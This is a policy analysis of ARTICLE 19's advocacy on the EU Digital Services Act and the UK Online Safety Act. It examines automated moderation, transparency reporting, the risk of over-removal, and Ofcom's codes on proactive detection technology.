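In February 2022, as the Parliament and the Council negotiated the final text, ARTICLE 19 urged them to accept several of the Parliament's amendments. The most important one for filtering provided that companies "shall not be obliged to use automated tools" for content moderation. The draft already banned general monitoring, but such a ban does not rule out scanning every upload for specific works, as the Court of Justice's copyright judgment showed two months later. The amendment would have ruled out any duty to use automated tools, for general or specific searches, but it would probably not have affected copyright filters because the Act leaves the EU's copyright rules in place.

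ARTICLE 19 opposed one of the Parliament's amendments, which would have made breaches of a platform's own terms a "systemic risk" that the platform had to reduce, because companies can change their terms whenever they like. The table compares ARTICLE 19's main requests from 2020 and 2022 with the final Act.

| ARTICLE 19's request | Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Keep conditional immunity | Yes (Article 6) |
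| Protect good-faith moderation | Yes (Article 7) |
| Keep the ban on general monitoring | Yes (Article 8) |
| Rule out any duty to use automated tools | No such provision in Article 8 |
| Protect encryption and anonymity | No explicit right to either |
| Publish false-positive and false-negative rates | Partly: "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15) |
| Notice-to-notice for private disputes | No: the platform decides on each notice (Article 16) |
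| Keep reported content up while the platform assesses it | No |
| Give users reasons and an appeal | Yes (Articles 17 and 20) |
| Regulate illegal content only | Partly: very large platforms must also reduce risks that lawful content can create (Articles 34 and 35) |
| Let users choose an outside provider | No: very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (Article 38) |
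| Fines below 4% of global turnover | No: up to 6% |

In *Will the Digital Services Act succeed in holding Big Tech accountable?* (July 2022), ARTICLE 19 welcomed the Act's focus on process and transparency. It pointed out that the survival of the monitoring ban had been "by no means a foregone conclusion" when politicians wanted platforms to do more. It mainly regretted the notice procedure, the vague rules on risk, and a late addition that lets the Commission require special measures from very large platforms in a crisis.

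### How the Act treats automated decisions

The Act allows a platform to remove a post without any human involvement. Its safeguards mostly apply afterwards:

1. The platform sends the author a statement of reasons. Under Article 17 this must identify the law or rule that the post broke, the facts behind the decision, and whether software detected the post or took part in the decision.
2. If someone had reported the post, Article 16 requires the platform to tell that person what it decided and whether it used automation.
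3. The author has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20 qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely on automation alone.
4. An author who loses can go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court.

These rules address much of ARTICLE 19's complaint that users have few ways to notice or contest a removal. They should also help people whose posts a filter blocks at upload, since Article 17 covers any restriction on the visibility of user-provided content. The rules make exceptions for bulk commercial spam, and small companies do not have to run a complaints system.

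The Act's main weakness on automation is that human review comes late, when a topical post may already have lost its value. Human review can also be inconsistent. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a Facebook video of a Pakistani politician who called in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times. One human reviewer thought it broke the rules, another thought it didn't, and specialists then reviewed it and decided it could stay up. Article 20's requirement for qualified staff therefore matters as much as its requirement for human involvement.

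Article 22 gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that a national regulator has approved. ARTICLE 19 had asked platforms to publish who their trusted flaggers were and what privileges they had. It also wanted platforms to be free to reject trusted flaggers' reports of suspected crimes without risking liability. The Act provides for a public list and annual reports, and a regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that submits poor notices. A platform may still reject a trusted flagger's report, but the report can give it knowledge of illegal content, and a cautious company may be reluctant to disagree with an approved expert.

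### What the transparency data show

Platforms must send a copy of most statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public DSA Transparency Database. No comparable record existed before the Act. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Checking them all at one minute each would take roughly 12,000 full-time reviewers.

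*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) explains that the database records separately whether software detected the content and whether it made the decision. This is the right distinction for testing ARTICLE 19's view that tools may detect content but people should decide on removal, but platforms have not applied it consistently. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), earlier studies found that Facebook and Instagram disclosed extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but recorded none in the database. X also recorded no automated decisions there, although its reports described some automation. An overall share of automated decisions calculated from such entries would be too low by an unknown amount.

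The EU tried to fix this with common templates for transparency reports, which took effect in July 2025. The European Commission says that the first reports in the new format, published in February 2026, make it easy to compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. But when Trujillo and colleagues checked those reports against the database, they found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms. Some platforms gave contradictory information in their reports and the database. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google said it may have overcounted because it is difficult to track people across devices, although the figure was for signed-in users. Some of these problems may be temporary, as these were the first reports under the new rules, but the researchers found that many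 of the faults identified in earlier studies remained.

A more basic problem with the reported error rates is that Article 15 does not define "rate of error". For the hypothetical filter discussed earlier, it could mean either the 1% of lawful posts wrongly flagged or the 91% of flags that were wrong. ARTICLE 19's request for false positives and false negatives was more precise. Very large platforms must break their accuracy figures down by EU language, which could eventually show whether their tools work worse in some languages. But outsiders would still have to take the figures on trust. Zornetta (2026) describes unverifiable platform disclosures as a longstanding problem and notes that critics have often seen transparency reports as public relations.

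Appeals provide a partial check because platforms must report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. However, these figures cover only the removals that users contest. A high reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were careless or that only people with strong cases complained, while a low rate may mean that the tools are accurate or that reviewers rarely disagree with them. To estimate over-removal, researchers would need to examine a random sample of removed posts, including those that nobody appealed.

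The database cannot supply that sample because it contains no posts. It often does not show whether the removed content was lawful. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined 25 real entries, one from each of 25 platforms, and in 20 of them the platform had not answered "no" when asked whether the content was illegal. This is a tiny sample, but the result fits earlier research on social media. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises that research, which found that platforms met the formal requirements but left out many optional but informative details. *Record Sufficiency* does not count the missing detail as a defect of the database, which has to leave out personal data.

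The Act has therefore done more to make moderation transparent to individual users than to the public. Users can now find out that a platform removed their post and demand that a person review the decision. Researchers can see far more moderation than before but still cannot tell how much of it was mistaken. Article 40 might fill this gap by giving approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues note that this right has met substantial obstacles in practice.

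### Does the Act encourage over-removal?

ARTICLE 19 predicted in 2022 that the Act would probably lead to over-removal, because Article 16 keeps the two features of notice and takedown that the organisation had objected to since 2013. The platform, not a court, judges each complaint, and it has an incentive to delete the post to protect its immunity.

Hosts in the EU have faced this incentive since 2000, and the Act weakens it somewhat. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so a platform can leave doubtful content online with less risk. ARTICLE 19 had supported a similar amendment. After a warning, platforms must also stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

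It is hard to tell from the database what effect the notice rules have had. Trujillo and colleagues report that earlier studies found platforms mostly cite their own terms of service and seldom the law. This suggests that most removals are not direct responses to legal notices. But a company may write its terms with regulators in mind, in which case a removal encouraged by the law would appear in the database as the company's own choice.

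American critics make a broader accusation. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) obtained internal documents from technology companies and concluded that European regulators use the Act to target "core political speech that is neither harmful nor illegal". According to CSIS's *Does the EU’s Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*, Brendan Carr, a commissioner at the US communications regulator, called the Act "incompatible with America's free speech tradition". ADF International (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, complained that the Commission's first formal review of the Act had ignored the free-speech concerns that more than 100 experts raised in a letter.

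The rules on systemic risk best support this accusation. Very large platforms must reduce risks to elections and public health, among other things, and legal posts can contribute to those risks. ARTICLE 19 warned that the terms were too vague and left too much for the companies and the Commission to decide. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, soon gave it reason to worry when he wrote to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation in October 2023, after the fighting in Gaza escalated, and demanded answers within 24 hours. ARTICLE 19, the digital rights group Access Now and 28 other organisations objected that disinformation is not automatically illegal and that the Act contains no such deadline. ARTICLE 19 and Access Now added in *Response to Commissioner Breton on civil society calls for a precise interpretation* (2024) that such a demand,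 accompanied by a reminder of the Act's sanctions, could push platforms into heavy-handed moderation.

Breton wrote to X again in August 2024, hours before its owner, Elon Musk, interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. ARTICLE 19's *Political posturing vs. human rights* (2024) called it "deeply problematic" to suggest that broadcasting an interview with a leading presidential candidate could conflict with the Act. ARTICLE 19 also could not see what, short of general monitoring, a platform was supposed to do about speech that had not yet happened. A regulator's letter can create the same pressure to filter as a badly drafted law, even though Article 8 of the Act forbids imposing a general duty to monitor.

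Breton's letters were not formal decisions, though, and the Commission's formal enforcement looks different. MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year* reports that the first fine under the Act was against X and followed two years of investigation. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these violations involved a failure to remove posts. The case doesn't disprove the accusation, because informal pressure would not show up in fines, but it does not fit the description of the Act as mainly a censorship tool.

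There is also a free-speech case for the Act. According to a commentary published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the Act's central purpose is to protect expression from the uncontrolled power of private platforms. The right to reasons and an appeal supports this view, since it applies even when a company is enforcing only its own rules. ARTICLE 19's objections to Article 16 remain sound, but repealing the whole Act would remove those protections. If the EU went back to the old directive, the incentive to delete would also remain.

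### ARTICLE 19's defence of the Act

ARTICLE 19 defended the Act more firmly as opposition to it grew. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. ARTICLE 19 signed a joint statement supporting all five, although it had twice criticised Breton's enforcement of the Act as commissioner. In *Supporting democracy defenders*, the signatories demanded that the US lift the bans and stop using the word "censorship" where none was taking place.

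Defending Breton's right to travel is consistent with criticising his letters. Other parts of the statement are harder to reconcile with ARTICLE 19's record. The signatories claimed that under the Act "speech is not limited", but ARTICLE 19 had predicted that platforms would remove too much legal content. They also asked very large platforms to recommit to the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. Much disinformation is lawful, and ARTICLE 19 had wanted regulation to stop at illegal content. A coalition statement is a compromise written for a particular moment, so *Watching the Watchmen* is probably a better guide to the organisation's detailed views.

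The other threat ARTICLE 19 sees is the EU's own plans to "simplify" its digital laws. In November 2025 it joined 126 other organisations in opposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission was about to propose. ARTICLE 19's *Uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* shows that the organisations' specific objections were about privacy and AI rules, but they also accused the EU of treating the Digital Services Act as "red tape". Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) warns that the Commission could later use a planned "digital fitness check", which will cover the Act, to justify deregulation.

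ARTICLE 19 and 12 other groups published their own recommendations in June 2026. According to CADE's *ARTICLE 19 and partners call for rights-based EU digital policy*, ARTICLE 19's Corinne Cath argued at the launch that rules on rights and transparency do not hold back digital development and that they help people understand how digital systems work. Simplification need not conflict with that aim. For instance, a single definition of an automated decision would save platforms work and make the database more reliable. Dropping the field would also save work, but it would hide how much platforms automate.

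ARTICLE 19 has also continued to ask for better enforcement. Its *Principles for a Human Rights-Centred Application of the DSA* presents proposals from an alliance to which the organisation belongs. The alliance wants enforcement free from political influence and a larger role for civil society inside and outside the EU. It also wants attention to how trusted-flagger schemes have worked elsewhere, so that governments and others do not abuse the European one.

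## The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires online services to prevent illegal content as well as remove it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes codes of practice on how to comply. Unlike EU law, the Act does not ban general monitoring, and Ofcom's codes already recommend automated detection of some material. ARTICLE 19 had warned of such a law five years earlier.

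### The 2018 evidence

In May 2018, a House of Lords committee was considering whether the internet needed new regulation. In *Written evidence (IRN0095)*, ARTICLE 19 advised against new rules on content. It asked the UK to keep conditional immunity, which it considered flawed but less damaging to free expression than the alternatives. If the state had to act, ARTICLE 19 wanted it to strengthen data protection, the rules on online political advertising and perhaps competition law. It also suggested that Social Media Councils could oversee moderation.

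In its evidence, ARTICLE 19 also identified a gap in UK law. The 2002 regulations implementing the E-Commerce Directive had left out the directive's ban on general monitoring. The directive still bound the UK as a member state, but after Brexit Parliament could require platforms to monitor everything. ARTICLE 19 called this "a form of prior restraint", meaning a restriction that takes effect before publication. It also said that algorithms were "inherently incapable" of detecting nuance or context, a claim that has held up less well than its legal warning.

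### The duty of care

The government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 proposed a "duty of care" that would make companies responsible for protecting users from harm. ARTICLE 19 strongly opposed it, arguing that such a duty "would inevitably require them to proactively monitor their networks". In its response to the consultation, ARTICLE 19 objected that the White Paper did not define the duty and covered private messaging and even the comment sections of individuals' websites. It also objected to the regulation of "legal but harmful" content, which the regulator would define and could keep extending. When the government answered the consultation, ARTICLE 19 warned that the duty could require "bulk surveillance of our communications through upload filters".

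Some supporters of a duty of care shared the worry about filters. The Carnegie UK Trust, a charity that had worked on the idea, wanted codes about how services are designed and run. The trust's *The Online Harms White Paper* warned that the government's emphasis on removing particular kinds of content could be read as a requirement for upload filtering and general monitoring. This suggests that "inevitably" was too strong. A duty to keep certain posts from appearing almost certainly involves reading every post, but services need not do that to slow viral sharing or limit contact from strangers.

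### ARTICLE 19 and the Online Safety Bill

The Bill that reached Parliament in March 2022 contained both kinds of duty. In its main analysis, published that April, ARTICLE 19 argued that platforms could prevent users from encountering illegal content only by monitoring all content. It objected that companies, not courts, would decide what was illegal, and that fines of up to 10% of global turnover would encourage them to remove anything controversial. The largest platforms would also have had to deal with lawful content that posed a risk of significant harm to "an appreciable number of adults". ARTICLE 19 thought this wording was too vague for users to know what they could post.

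The Bill required companies to "have regard" to free expression, but ARTICLE 19 pointed out that a company adopting Ofcom's recommended measures would automatically satisfy this duty, so it would have little reason to consider the effect on speech. ARTICLE 19 also signed a letter from the Save Online Speech Coalition (2022) that asked the UN's expert on free expression to intervene.

ARTICLE 19 narrowed its requests to Parliament as the Bill advanced, asking for changes rather than outright rejection. In January 2023, it asked MPs to reject an amendment under which managers could be imprisoned for breaches of the child-safety duties. When the Bill reached the Lords, ARTICLE 19 and other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, asked peers to oppose the Bill's "intrusion into private messaging", as EFF reported. Before the final Lords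 debate that September, ARTICLE 19 asked the government to remove clause 122, the power to require scanning of private messages, or at least to guarantee that it would not undermine end-to-end encryption.

| ARTICLE 19's objection | Act as passed |
|---|---|
| A duty of care would lead to monitoring | Safety duties kept; no ban on general monitoring |
| Companies would decide what is illegal | Kept |
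| "Legal but harmful" content for adults | Duty removed; duties on lawful content harmful to children kept |
| Scanning of private messages | Power kept |
| Weak duty to "have regard" to free expression | Partly met: "particular regard", with free expression defined by reference to Article 10 of the European Convention |
| Fines of up to 10% of global turnover | Kept |
| Prison for managers over child safety | Narrower offence added |

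ARTICLE 19's clearest success, shared with many other critics, was the removal of the duty on content harmful to adults. Instead, the largest services must offer adults tools to see less of certain kinds of lawful content, which is close to the user-controlled filtering ARTICLE 19 supported in 2016. The stronger wording on free expression also helps, and Iptegrity's *Online Safety Bill* welcomed the reference to the Convention as protection against heavy-handed removal. But companies only have to take free expression into account, whereas they must act on illegal content.

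The dispute over private messages ended less clearly. ARTICLE 19 had joined more than 80 organisations and experts in asking the government to exempt end-to-end encrypted services, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read. To scan such messages, a company would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption. According to TechRadar's *Online Safety Bill*, ministers said in September 2023 that they would postpone scanning until it was "technically feasible". But the scanning clause stayed in the Bill, and the ministers' assurance does not bind later governments.

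### How the Act leads to automation

Section 10 of the Act requires services to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering "priority illegal content", which covers many offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and encouraging suicide. Services must also minimise how long such content stays online. A service that waits for reports can satisfy only part of this duty, because at least one person must see a post before reporting it. The Act does not require every service to use a filter, but a large platform cannot check every post by hand before anyone sees it.

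Under section 192, a company must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It must consider the relevant information reasonably available to it, which depends partly on the company's size and on whether people, software or both make the judgement. This standard is well below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

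Ofcom's codes turn these duties into specific measures. Companies may use other methods, but following the codes counts as complying with the Act, so companies have a strong reason to adopt what Ofcom recommends. The codes can recommend proactive technology, the Act's term for tools that detect content or behaviour without waiting for a user's report. They cannot recommend using it to analyse private messages.

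Ofcom can require a service to scan private messages only by issuing a notice under section 121 (clause 122 in the Bill). Such a notice can order the service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content in public posts, or child sexual abuse material in public posts and private messages. Ofcom explains that the government must first approve minimum standards of accuracy, and tools must be accredited as meeting them. Ofcom must also find the notice necessary and proportionate. ARTICLE 19 objects that even a tool that made no mistakes would end the confidentiality of encrypted messages.

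### An ambiguous protest post

In July 2025, the government banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law, and the group's co-founder challenged the ban in court. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to express support for a banned group while reckless about whether doing so will encourage others to support it. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a woman at a demonstration holding a sign that supports a banned group, with the caption "My mum. So proud of her."

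The post could endorse the group or express pride in a woman who risked arrest to oppose the ban. The photograph may also predate the ban. A court could hear from the person who posted it and look at their other statements, the intended audience and the date of the photograph. A tool that analyses only the image and caption has none of this evidence. It can identify the group's name on the sign, but the name doesn't show which reading is right.

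Under section 192, a careful moderator could leave the post online, because an ambiguous caption may not give reasonable grounds to infer recklessness. However, the company also has to look for signs of a defence, and a short post is unlikely to contain any. Ofcom's code also lets a company judge a suspected post by its own terms if those terms ban that kind of illegal content. A company whose terms prohibit all praise of banned groups could therefore delete the photograph without considering what the person meant.

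Graham Smith, a technology lawyer whom ARTICLE 19 quoted in its 2018 evidence, argues in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) that guilt for many offences can depend on information from outside the platform, which proactive technology will always lack. Better language models cannot fully solve this problem because the missing facts are not in the post.

### Ofcom's 2025 proposals

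Ofcom published its first codes on illegal content in December 2024, and they took effect in March 2025. For social media and other services that host users' posts, the codes recommended proactive technology only against child sexual abuse material. This technology checks images against lists of known hashes and links against lists of known web addresses. Ofcom had also considered keyword searches for fraud but left them out.

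In June 2025 it proposed much more. Services would use perceptual hash matching, which also recognises slightly altered copies, for terrorism content and for intimate images shared without consent. Certain larger services would assess whether suitable technology existed to detect the following, and use it if so:

- previously unknown child sexual abuse images, and links to such material
- grooming
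- fraud
- encouragement of suicide
- some content that is lawful but harmful to children

Ofcom also proposed keeping possibly illegal posts out of recommendation feeds until a moderator had cleared them.

The proposals set no minimum accuracy for this technology. A company would have to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account the risk on its service, the share of flags that were wrong and how well the company could catch those mistakes. People would have to review "an appropriate proportion" of flagged content, giving priority to the flags most likely to be wrong. The hypothetical filter described earlier would not automatically fail, even though 91% of its flags were wrong. In its draft guidance, Ofcom said only that providers "may conclude" that a tool is unsuitable if false positives remain consistently high and cannot be reduced.

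Smith considers this too vague to satisfy the first part of the three-part test, which requires the law to set precise limits on speech. Two similar companies could accept very different numbers of wrongful removals, and Ofcom itself acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith also points out that a flag gives only "reason to suspect" illegality, which is weaker than the Act's "reasonable grounds to infer". A second check is therefore essential, but if people review only some of the flags, another automated system could apparently check the rest.

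Ofcom had some reason not to set a single error rate, because the right rate depends on the harm and on whether the tool deletes posts or only selects them for review. Smith accepts that Ofcom has to be both flexible about technology and predictable for users, but doubts that it can be. Requiring human review before any removal that depended on context would have met much of his objection without setting an error rate.

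ARTICLE 19 opposed mandatory filters and asked for a "human in the loop" in its September 2020 response to an Ofcom consultation on video-sharing platforms. It also wanted companies to publish error rates and assess whether their filters removed lawful posts or were biased against particular groups. Ofcom's 2025 proposals included human review and attention to bias, but left the amount of review largely to the companies.

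### What Ofcom decided in 2026

Ofcom dealt with intimate images first, deciding on 18 May 2026 to recommend hash matching for them. A ministerial statement of 1 June, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, said that relevant services would have to use this technology or "demonstrably equivalent tools".

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November announced decisions on the other proposals. Ofcom will recommend that certain services:

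- use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images
- use hash matching for terrorism content
- remove illegal content from children's recommendation feeds
- ban users who share child sexual abuse material, and penalise UK users who share other illegal content

Ofcom also extended hash matching for known abuse images to more services. These measures still have to go through a parliamentary process. The announced decisions do not include automated detection of fraud, grooming or suicide content. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology for "a broader range of harms".

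This is narrower than the 2025 plan and mostly closer to what ARTICLE 19 could accept. However, its exception for child sexual abuse images suits matching known images better than detecting new ones, because a classifier has to estimate from the picture whether the person is a child and whether the image is sexual. It could mistake a parent's bath-time photograph for abuse, so human review matters more for detecting new images.

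Intimate images raise a different problem, since the picture does not show whether the person in it consented to its publication. A hash list can supply that information if the person reported the image themselves, although a match is only as reliable as the report.

Ofcom's decisions on terrorism content conflict most with ARTICLE 19's argument, because a hash cannot show why someone posted a clip. The new penalties make a mistake more serious, because a user could lose access to an account as well as a post. In 2018, ARTICLE 19 asked platforms to terminate accounts only as a last resort.

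### The case for detection before reports

Ofcom's main reply is that a system based on reports leaves victims to find the content themselves. In its May 2026 decision, it says that victims of intimate image abuse struggle to get images removed and fear that they will resurface. Identity Week's *Tech platforms told to use detection technology* quotes Emma Pickering of Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, who welcomed the recommendation. Hash matching is well suited to this harm because the same image often returns after a platform deletes it. Notice-to-notice would be a poor substitute because the victim would have to complain about each copy.

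Ofcom also argues that its measures contain safeguards. According to the 2025 consultation, detection alone does not lead to removal, because flagged content goes through the service's normal moderation. Ofcom considered the interference with free expression proportionate, given the severity of the harms, its criteria on accuracy and bias, and protections elsewhere in the codes. Users can complain if a service removes their posts, but the Act, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, does not forbid companies to decide such complaints by automation alone.

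Ofcom's case is strongest for known abuse images and for intimate images that victims have reported. It is weaker for terrorism content, which depends more on context.

### Evidence of over-removal

There is little evidence of over-removal under the Act so far. The first codes have applied only since March 2025, and the proactive technology in them targeted child sexual abuse material, where lawful copies are rare. The UK also has no equivalent of the EU's public database of moderation decisions. A low number of documented mistakes would therefore be weak evidence of how the terrorism measure will work.

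The figures ARTICLE 19 gave Ofcom in 2020 are suggestive, but they predate the Act and concern companies' own rules. YouTube relied more heavily on filters early in the pandemic, and its removals rose from about 6 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 to more than 11 million in the second. The BBC reported that YouTube reversed about half of the removals that users appealed, though this is not the error rate for all removals. Facebook restored nearly 300,000 pieces of terrorism-related content in the first quarter without an appeal, so mistakes in this category can be numerous even when few people contest them.

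Critics also complain that the Act's protections for speech are arriving late. The Free Speech Union's *Peers warn Technology Secretary* (2026) reports that 56 peers wrote to the technology secretary in February 2026 to complain that crucial free speech protections in the Act were still not in force, almost a year after companies had to begin complying with the first codes on illegal content. The general secretary of the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, coordinated the letter.
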